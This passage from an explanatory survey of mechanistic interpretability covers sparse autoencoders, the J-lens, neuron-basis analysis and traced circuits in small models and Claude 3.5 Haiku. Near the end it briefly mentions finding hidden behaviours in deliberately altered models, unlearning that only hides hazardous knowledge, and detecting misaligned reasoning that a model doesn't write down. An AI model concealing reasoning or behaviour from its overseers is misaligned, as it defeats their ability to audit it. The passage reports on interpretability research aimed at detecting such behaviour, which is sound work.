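The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which charges for every entry in use, so the autoencoder rebuilds each activation from only a few entries. (Researchers usually fix the length of each column at 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the columns long and the strengths tiny.)

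The chess text has activations of −0.5 and 0.87. A dictionary with entries along the axes would need two of them to represent it, with a total strength of 1.37. A single entry in the chess direction could represent it with a strength of 1. The penalty therefore favours the chess direction, even though the training doesn't specify chess as a concept to find. After training, a person or a language model reads the texts on which each entry was strongest and writes a short label for it.

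The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate how strong a feature is. If the chess feature has a true strength of 1 and its entry has strength *f*, the total is (1 − *f*)² + λ*f*, which is smallest at *f* = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the entry is 0.9 instead of 1. Many later designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest entries.

Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, and the method doesn't determine how many features the network has. If the dictionary is too small, distinct features have to share entries. A dictionary that is too large can also produce misleading entries. Suppose rain and chess often appear together, and the dictionary has a spare entry. Rebuilding their sum exactly from separate entries incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. The sum, (0.5, 0.87), has length 1, so a single "rain and chess" entry incurs a penalty of only 1. The combined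 entry therefore scores better on the objective, even if every later layer handles rain and chess separately.

### Different dictionaries from the same model

In 2025, Leask and colleagues reported in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that dictionaries of different sizes do not converge on one list of features. When they inserted entries from large dictionaries into small ones, some improved the reconstruction because they captured information the small dictionary had missed. Others were variants of entries it already had. The researchers then trained a second autoencoder on the directions in an existing autoencoder's dictionary and found that many entries could be broken down into simpler ones. An entry for Einstein, for instance, broke down into entries for scientists, Germany and famous people.

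The features an autoencoder learns also depend on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With a dictionary of 131,000 entries for one MLP in Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features appeared under different seeds. Autoencoders with the original sparsity penalty had more features in common across seeds than those that kept the *k* largest entries. They concluded that a dictionary should be seen as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses.

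Sparse autoencoders can yield plausible labels even for random networks, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, so such labels do not show that the units are the right ones. The autoencoders' dictionaries also leave a lot out. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing the residual stream at one layer with a state-of-the-art autoencoder's reconstruction usually lowered next-token prediction to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq argued that papers often hid this by reporting loss (a measure of how bad the predictions are) on a linear scale. A good model's rise from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same on that scale as a poor model's rise from 4.5 to 5.0, although the first is much worse.

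In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results from a practical test of sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. A plain linear probe on the activations did this almost perfectly. Classifiers that used a couple of dozen autoencoder features could fit the training data but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar prompts. The team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

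This comparison was somewhat unfair to autoencoders, because a probe starts with labelled examples of what it has to find. Autoencoders are for finding things nobody has thought to label, and a dictionary can be useful for that without being unique. Still, these results are poor evidence for decomposition. If a different seed gives different parts, researchers need another reason to think that any one set is the network's own.

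### Directions and pieces of the weights

Researchers can also work with directions without training a dictionary. This approach relies on the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. In Olah's 2024 version, a network combines concepts by adding their directions and represents a concept's intensity by the size of the vector. Some concepts need more than one dimension. The days of the week, for example, form a ring in two dimensions. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread treats such multidimensional features as a minor complication, but says that if representations are not mathematically linear, "it's back to the drawing board".

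Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, offers evidence that language models respond to directions in a less orderly way than the hypothesis implies. Hewitt trained one steering vector that produces four different behaviours at four different strengths, whereas a larger vector should mean more of the same concept if the hypothesis holds. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer the model towards a different task but together steer it towards an unrelated third.

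Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so they may push the model into states it never reaches on ordinary text, much as steering pushed the adding network's total to 27. The experiments therefore show that a direction can lack a fixed meaning, but not that models normally store four concepts on one line. A researcher who finds a "deception direction" at one strength cannot assume it has the same effect at another.

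Parameter decomposition starts from the weights. It writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

where each piece reads the activations along one direction, *v*, and writes along another, *u*. Training adjusts the pieces so that most of them can be removed on any given input without much effect on the output. A piece of this kind is a small operation, such as "if the text is about chess, make 'bishop' more likely", whereas a direction in activation space is only a state. That is attractive, because two sets of activations can look alike while later layers treat them differently.

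Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, draws on results from one such method, Goodfire's VPD, which found fewer active pieces in the MLPs than there were neurons. If the MLPs used superposition to perform many more computations than they have neurons, one would expect more active pieces than neurons.

### The J-lens and the J-space

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens gives every token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer, so each direction is labeled by its token.

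The J-lens improves on the method that Merullo and colleagues used to track the change from "Poland" to "Warsaw". That method applies the final unembedding after every layer, which assumes that directions mean the same thing throughout the network. In early layers they often don't, and the method produces nonsense. The J-lens corrects for the difference by estimating how a small change at one layer affects the end of the computation.

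If an experimenter nudges the residual stream at layer ℓ, the effect spreads through the remaining layers and alters the final stream at that position and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of these sensitivities, with an entry for how much each final number moves per unit of change in each earlier one. The Anthropic researchers averaged the Jacobians over many positions in a thousand prompts:

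$$J_\ell = \underset{t \le t'}{\text{mean}}\ \frac{\partial h_L(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}, \qquad \text{lens}(x) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\, x)\big)$$

Here *L* is the last layer, *t* is the position of the nudge, *t*′ is the position where its effect is measured, *x* is the activation to be read, and *W*_U is the unembedding. The result is a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Averaging matters because one prompt might link a direction to a word by accident. Each row of the matrix *W*_U *J*_ℓ is the direction for one token.

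There are more of these directions than dimensions, so combinations of them could reproduce almost any activation. The Anthropic researchers therefore defined the J-space as the activations that are combinations of only a few directions, typically at most 25, with no negative coefficients. The J-space component never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

The J-space has a large influence on what the model reports. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" was prominent in the lens just before the answer, and swapping the soccer direction for the rugby one made the model answer "Rugby". To check whether any direction related to a concept would have worked as well, they divided the model's whole representation of each concept into a J-space part, with 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part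 brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder, rescaled to the same size. The 5% effect disappeared when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives the example of the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in the lens partway through, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the representation of "spider" with that of "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" in the same way changes the answers to questions about the capital, language, continent and currency, so several computations must use the same representation.

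Deleting the most active J-space contents at every point in a text brought multi-step reasoning close to zero, but the model still wrote fluently, classified sentiment and pulled facts out of passages about as well as before. In another experiment, replacing "Spanish" with "French" while the model read a Spanish passage led it to name the language as French, yet it continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The model must have used at least two representations of the language, and the lens gave access to only one.

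The J-space is therefore a useful unit for only some questions. Each of its directions corresponds to a word, so the directions are readable from the start, but concepts that take several tokens require an extension of the method. In roughly the first third of the model, the readings are mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) traced some of this noise to particular positions that corrupt the average, and described an improved version of the method that discards most of them.

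The J-lens also has trouble with a quantity that a network stores as a size. In the adding network, *h* is the running total, the network's most important variable, and each answer *s* gets a score of 2*hs* − *s*². The lens keeps each score's sensitivity to *h*, which is 2*s*, and drops the fixed term −*s*². It would therefore list 18, the largest answer, first whether the total was 3 or 17.

### The return to neurons

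Neurons came back into favour partly because researchers began to look at what a neuron does to the rest of the network, as well as at what makes it fire. In most recent language models, a neuron takes two readings of the residual stream and multiplies them:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

The neuron then adds *a* times a fixed vector, *w*, to the stream. SiLU is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged, so the first reading acts as a gate. The second reading can be positive or negative, so the neuron can add or subtract *w*. Researchers often study these two "poles" separately.

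Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a description in terms of MLP neurons is just as sparse as one in terms of sparse autoencoder features. This removed one of the main reasons for training a dictionary of features. They also developed a method for tracing circuits through neurons and found circuits with only about 100 neurons.

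In the October essay, Cammarata makes the much broader claim that networks were never tangled. Cammarata helped write *Zoom In* and now thinks the paper misread its best-known evidence. One example was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. Cammarata reports that nothing in the network reads that combination, and that nobody seems to have published a second circuit of the same kind. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata also now thinks the neuron for cats and cars detects a V shape common to both.

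The best evidence in the essay comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were interpretable. Cammarata kept the size and training data the same but added newer architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each kind. This counts against the idea that lack of space forces a network to pack unrelated things together, which predicts that the smallest networks would do so most.

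Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts responding during training to new inputs related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw the neuron only after training might think its triggers were unrelated.

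In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. These figures depend on how much weight the auditor gives to weak activations and on what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges this and calls the essay a working hypothesis. The definition of a job matters because almost any list of triggers could count as one job if "related" is defined loosely enough.

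Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the claim more precisely in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many small MLPs called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the loss rose by only 2.9%.

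Bushnaq's point about loss applies here too. Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020 that loss falls roughly as the 0.05 power of training compute. On that estimate, a 2.9% rise in loss is about what one would expect from training the model with a little over half the compute. That reduction is significant, but much smaller than the one Bushnaq estimated for inserting a sparse autoencoder at a single layer.

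Tigges and colleagues next traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. They grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or had one that accounted for nearly all their causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a second, rare mode for tornadoes.

Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. Given only the description, another model was 95% accurate at telling passages that made the neuron fire from random text. This is a fairly easy test, since random text seldom has anything to do with what the neuron responds to. A harder test was to predict the neuron's strong activations token by token and replace the real values with the predictions. This undid 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, relative to the most that such a test could undo. A model also used the descriptions to write passages that activated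 neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses the J-lens to study neurons. Each neuron adds or subtracts a fixed vector, so applying the lens to that vector gives a list of the words it promotes. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes "John" more likely, an effect that an automated description of the neuron's triggers did not mention.

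In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers, and the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. The 1% figure may be too low, however, because it relies on the J-lens, which is likely to miss anything a neuron contributes that has no word of its own.

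### Doubts about clean neurons

The sparsity result in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* comes from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, finding how many neurons each model needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has about 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many per token.

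| Dense model family | Range of sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

These dense models, which use every MLP in full for every token, all needed a larger share than the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. Part of the difference arises because the 7.8% excludes their model's shared expert, which processes every token and which they left untouched. Including it raises the share to about 18%, although inneratom-ai found that ranking all the neurons together would lower it to 12%.

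The router may also make neurons in these models look more selective than they are. If it sends only chemistry tokens to an expert, the neurons there will seem to specialise in chemistry. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. No one has run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, whose router depends less on which token it is handling.

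A high neuron count is compatible with small circuits. About 100 neurons may be enough to account for one grammatical choice, while preserving the model's full next-token predictions takes hundreds of thousands. The count doesn't show whether each neuron is interpretable, but it does undermine the idea that interpretable neurons make a large model simple.

Linsefors thinks that MLP neurons are probably free of superposition but that the residual stream uses it. She argues that if networks used superposition everywhere, interference between overlapping directions would build up from one computation to the next, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit of compression. Compression is more useful in the residual stream, which has to carry the results of every earlier layer in far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. This argument applies only to networks at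 or near full capacity, because others don't have to compress anything.

If Linsefors is right, researchers cannot rely on neurons alone. Neurons in different layers communicate only through the residual stream, and so do attention heads, which contain no MLP neurons. A person could know what every neuron does and still need an account of directions in the stream to work out what passes between them.

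Other researchers doubt how much has changed. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford said that the October essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier, although his paper *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) had described "incredible" technical progress and a fast-growing number of successes. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings is understood, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Cammarata has agreed that some readers took the claims too far, and considers it an open question how important combinations of neurons are.

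Goodfire also has money at stake. It sells interpretability products, and according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, it held talks with OpenAI in 2026 about an acquisition or partnership. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. This is a reason to give more weight to results from outside the company. Arora and colleagues provide some, as do Shone and Dunlap, but neither group tested the estimate that 90% of neuron poles have one main job. inneratom-ai plans to test it. The estimate could also depend on the choice of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt.

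### From readable units to readable behaviour

Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% measure different things. The first is the share of neurons whose function someone can name, and the second is the share of the model's computation that anyone can explain.

A network's units can be easy to describe even when its overall behaviour has no short description. In the adding network that works like a printed table, each of the 100 hidden units has a perfect description, such as "fires for 3 and 4, and raises the score of 7". The overall behaviour is also easy to describe, because all the entries follow the rule of addition. If the table instead recorded 100 people's telephone numbers, each unit would be just as easy to describe, but the entries would follow no rule, and the shortest description of what the network does would be the complete list. Much of a language model's factual knowledge may also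 consist of entries that follow no rule.

A neuron-by-neuron account of a model's computation can be too long for a person to read. With a ten-word description for each neuron, an account of how the largest Gemma 3 model processes one token would run to nearly three million words, and it would not yet cover how the neurons affect one another. AI agents, which already write the descriptions, could read it, but a person would then have to trust their summary. The person would also want to know which parts of the account matter for the behaviour in question, and labels on neurons do not identify those parts.

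Readable neurons are still useful without a complete explanation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they write, with no further training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that experimenters had altered. Neurons also helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods tested seem to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

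Each of these uses starts with a specific question and involves finding the few neurons relevant to it. Anthropic's interpretability team has also moved towards specific questions. For years its main aim was to decompose models fully into interpretable components and describe how those components interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team is also studying models at other levels of abstraction, where the useful units may be larger than any neuron or feature.

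## Behaviours that have been traced to circuits

The best evidence for the reductionist assumption comes from a few behaviours that researchers have traced through a network from input to output. The two classic studies, from 2022 and 2023, used models that are tiny by current standards, but researchers still test new methods on the same tasks.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do modular addition, in which the count starts again at a fixed number called the modulus. A clock face has a modulus of 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The transformer was trained with a modulus of 113, so 100 + 20 makes 7.

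The model was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this kind of delayed learning grokking.

The network had learned to treat numbers as positions on a circle. The method is easiest to follow with a modulus of 7, where each number is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4°, further round than the one before. To add 5 and 4:

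1. The embedding places 5 at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into a total of 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°. That is the position of 2.
3. The output matrices score each possible answer by how close its position is to the total.

The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle instead of the angle itself, and combines them using rules from school trigonometry:

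$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$
$$\sin(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \sin\theta_a\cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a\sin\theta_b$$

For 5 and 4, the first rule gives (−0.22 × −0.90) − (−0.97 × −0.43) = −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9°. The score of an answer *c* is then cos(θₐ + θ_b − θ_c), which reaches 1 only when *c* is correct:

| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
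|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With 113 numbers on the circle, the answers on either side of the correct one would score 0.998, almost the same as the correct answer. The network separates them better by using five circles at once. Moving from one number to the next takes 14/113 of a turn on the first circle, and 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. An answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998 on the first circle, because eight steps make almost a full turn, but it scores lower on the others. If all five circles count equally, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer.

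Nanda and colleagues found this method in the weights. Only six of the 56 possible step sizes, or frequencies, were at all prominent in the embedding, and later parts of the network used five of them. The matrix that converts the MLP's neurons into scores could have used more than a hundred independent directions in the neurons' activations. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, were enough to reproduce it almost perfectly. The corresponding cosine or sine of the sum accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance in the activations along these directions.

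They then tested the account with ablations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse, whereas keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%. When they deleted the ten directions from the MLP's activations, the network did worse than random guessing. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each based on a single frequency. The loss rose by only 3%, and accuracy stayed the same.

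The network performed better when researchers deleted everything the explanation left out, which is unusual. The deleted parts seem to have been mostly noise.

Nanda and colleagues also used this explanation to study training, by measuring the network's performance with and without the five frequencies. They found that the circuit formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while accuracy on unseen pairs barely changed. The sudden improvement came afterwards, when weight decay (a pressure during training to keep weights small) removed the answers that the network had memorised earlier.

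This is about the strongest evidence there is for decomposition and legibility, but it tells us much less about localisation. Although the network uses only five frequencies, most of its neurons take part, and a network that does only one thing has little reason to confine it to a small area. On stability, Nanda and colleagues got broadly similar results with other moduli and numbers of layers, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that training settings can lead networks to add by different mechanisms. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that they could not predict when the sudden improvement would come.

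Later researchers have extended the result. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes the same trigonometric rules in an image-generating model that adds numbers shown as pictures. Modular multiplication looked less promising because networks that had learned it seemed to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they only appeared to do so because they had been analysed with a tool suited to addition.

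The networks turn multiplication into addition by using discrete logarithms, the exponents that express each number as a power of a fixed base. With a modulus of 7 and a base of 3, the number 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵, so 4 × 5 is 3⁴⁺⁵, or 3⁹. Powers of 3 repeat every six steps, so 3⁹ equals 3³, which is 6, the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. When the researchers rearranged the numbers by their logarithms, the embedding again used only a few frequencies and the neurons formed clear groups.

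A mechanism can therefore look incomprehensible until someone describes it in the right terms. That is encouraging, but mathematicians had worked out the theory of discrete logarithms long before anyone looked for them in a network, whereas nobody has an equivalent theory of deception.

### Choosing between two names

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied a behaviour that GPT-2 Small had picked up from ordinary text in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". It gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3% of examples, by an average margin of 3.56. Makelov and colleagues later used the same task to test patching.

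Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They replaced what one attention head sent to a particular destination with what it sent on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how much the margin fell. Once they knew which heads affected the output directly, they looked for the heads that affected those, and so on. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups:

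| Group | What the heads do |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token heads | Connect the second "John" to the first and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | Detect the same repetition by another route, using information from the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns the name movers away from "John" |
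| Name mover heads | Copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Take over the copying if the name movers stop working |

Together, these heads find the names, rule out the one that appears twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues directly tested whether the three name movers copy names by feeding them the internal representations of many names. Over 95% of the time, the name fed in was among the five that the head promoted most, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers also found that the S-inhibition heads mostly transmit the position of the repeated name and rely less on which name it is.

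Surprisingly, disabling all three name movers at once lowered the margin by only 5%, because backup heads took over. This was an early example of the self-repair that makes ablation hard to interpret. It also complicates decomposition, because what a backup head does depends on whether the name movers are working.

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. Let *M* be the whole model, and let *F*(*C*) be the average margin when the heads outside the circuit *C* are fixed at their averages.

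**Faithfulness** requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so that *F*(*C*) is close to *F*(*M*). The circuit's margin was 3.10, or 87% of the model's 3.56.

**Completeness** requires the two to stay close when experimenters remove the same heads, *K*, from both:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \approx 0 \quad \text{for every } K \subseteq C$$

Suppose a model has two separate circuits that can each perform a task. An explanation that includes only one would pass the faithfulness test but wrongly predict that the model fails when that circuit is disabled. The 26-head circuit did well when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original margin.

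**Minimality** requires every head to matter in some circumstances. For each head, the researchers found a set of other heads such that, once those were removed, removing this head too changed the margin by at least 1% of its original value.

An incomplete circuit could still score high on faithfulness. A smaller circuit without backup or negative heads came within about 0.1 of the model's margin, closer than the full 26-head circuit, though the smaller circuit was much easier to show to be incomplete.

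The circuit also has a large gap, because it includes only attention heads and Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running throughout. They could remove any one MLP except the first without much harm, but removing all the later ones destroyed the behaviour, and they did not investigate why. They also could not explain what makes the S-inhibition heads attend to the repeated name. The study is good evidence that a few heads control the choice of name, and that several of them have roles a person can describe. It doesn't show that those heads could perform the task without much of the rest of the model.

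### What a faithfulness score measures

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with small and apparently reasonable changes and got very different scores. The 87% figure therefore depends on how the test is run, and is not a reliable measure of how much of the behaviour the circuit explains.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, which fits the original description better, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit usually favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores fell when they ablated heads at every position in the sentence, or used activations from another sentence instead of averages. Some combinations produced scores below 0%, meaning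 the circuit favoured the wrong name.

The circuit's score also depends on whether the margins are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the model's margins on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average about 138%. Wang and colleagues used the first method. The second gave substantially higher scores on the real data. Scores for individual prompts varied so much that a few were in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

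Some of this disagreement arises because different ablations test different things. Setting a head's output to zero removes everything it contributes, including any information that the next word should be a name. Setting it to its average over similar sentences keeps that information and removes only what varies, such as which names appear. Wang and colleagues' circuit therefore helps explain why the model prefers "Mary" to "John", but not why it produces a name at all, which it does less reliably. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts GPT-2 Small's accuracy on the task at about 80%, probably because it counts an answer as correct only when the right name scores higher than every other word.

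Miller and colleagues showed that whether a connection counts as part of a circuit can depend on how researchers remove its activity. They used tiny transformers compiled from existing programs, so the correct circuits were known. One of these transformers calculates what fraction of the characters so far are the letter "x". It has a connection that supplies only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Researchers who replace that connection's activity with activity from another input will therefore see no change and leave it out of the circuit, but if they set the activity to zero, the calculation breaks and they will include it.

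Earlier researchers decided which connections belonged in the correct circuit by replacing activations with zeros, then tested three automatic search methods that replaced them with activations from other inputs. All three methods seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation to define the circuit and to search for it, all three found it perfectly.

A faithfulness score is meaningful only if researchers state what they replaced, where, what they replaced it with and how they averaged the results. Miller and colleagues compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had made all the same choices. These differences weaken any general claim about how localised behaviours are, because the size of a circuit depends partly on the ablation used to find it.

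### Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Attention heads are large and do many jobs, and the researchers considered neurons too polysemantic to use, so they built a second model with parts that were easier to interpret and traced the computation through that.

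Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how this works. A sparse autoencoder doesn't show how the network computed the activations it rebuilds. A transcoder uses features to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it can stand in for the MLP. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

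$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{j \le \ell} W_{j \to \ell}\, f_j$$

Here *f*ⱼ is the list of feature strengths at layer *j*, and *ŷ* is the predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ. The largest version for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on a typical token.

Substituting these features for all the MLPs produces a replacement model, which is a rough copy of the original. In a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's about half the time on prompts that were neither too easy nor beyond the model. Ameisen and colleagues make a corrected copy for each prompt. They add error terms for the difference between the features' output and the MLPs' output, and they fix the attention patterns, which determine where each head copies information from, at their original values. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that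 prompt, but because it is built to do so, the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

Fixing those values makes the interactions between features simple. The input to a feature *t* is a sum of contributions from earlier features and error terms:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where *a*ₛ is the strength of the earlier feature and *w* is the weight between the two. Each contribution becomes an arrow in an attribution graph, which can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. An algorithm removes the less important ones, and researchers then group similar features by hand.

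"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The paper's attribution graph contains two routes to the answer. One is a memorised link between the two cities. In the other, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin".

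Lindsey and colleagues then tested this in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model named the capital of a different state. Replacing the Texas features with ones for California made the model answer "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model uses an intermediate representation of the state.

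In a second example, the model prepares a word well before writing it. Asked for a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there led the model to write a different line ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, inserting features for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with the chosen word 70% of the time. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half the poems they examined, either because their tools missed them or because the model doesn't always plan its rhymes.

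The researchers also found features that do the same job in very different settings. One responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. It is active on 36 + 59 and on a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers substituted a feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model gave the year as 1998. This is some of the best evidence that a feature's role is stable across inputs, because they had identified the feature from simple sums.

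These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They and Ameisen and colleagues give several reasons:

- The graphs show what information attention heads move, but not why the heads choose those positions. Asked to pick the year that the Second World War ended from three options, Haiku chose the right letter. The graph traced this to a feature that was active on the correct option, but couldn't show how the model had identified that option.
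- Error terms have no explanation. In a request for malware written with scrambled capital letters, almost everything on the scrambled words was error, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.
- Features are often narrower than the concepts people care about. Among twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active on all twelve.
- The graphs omit inactive features, although a model may behave as it does because something suppressed a feature that would otherwise have been active.

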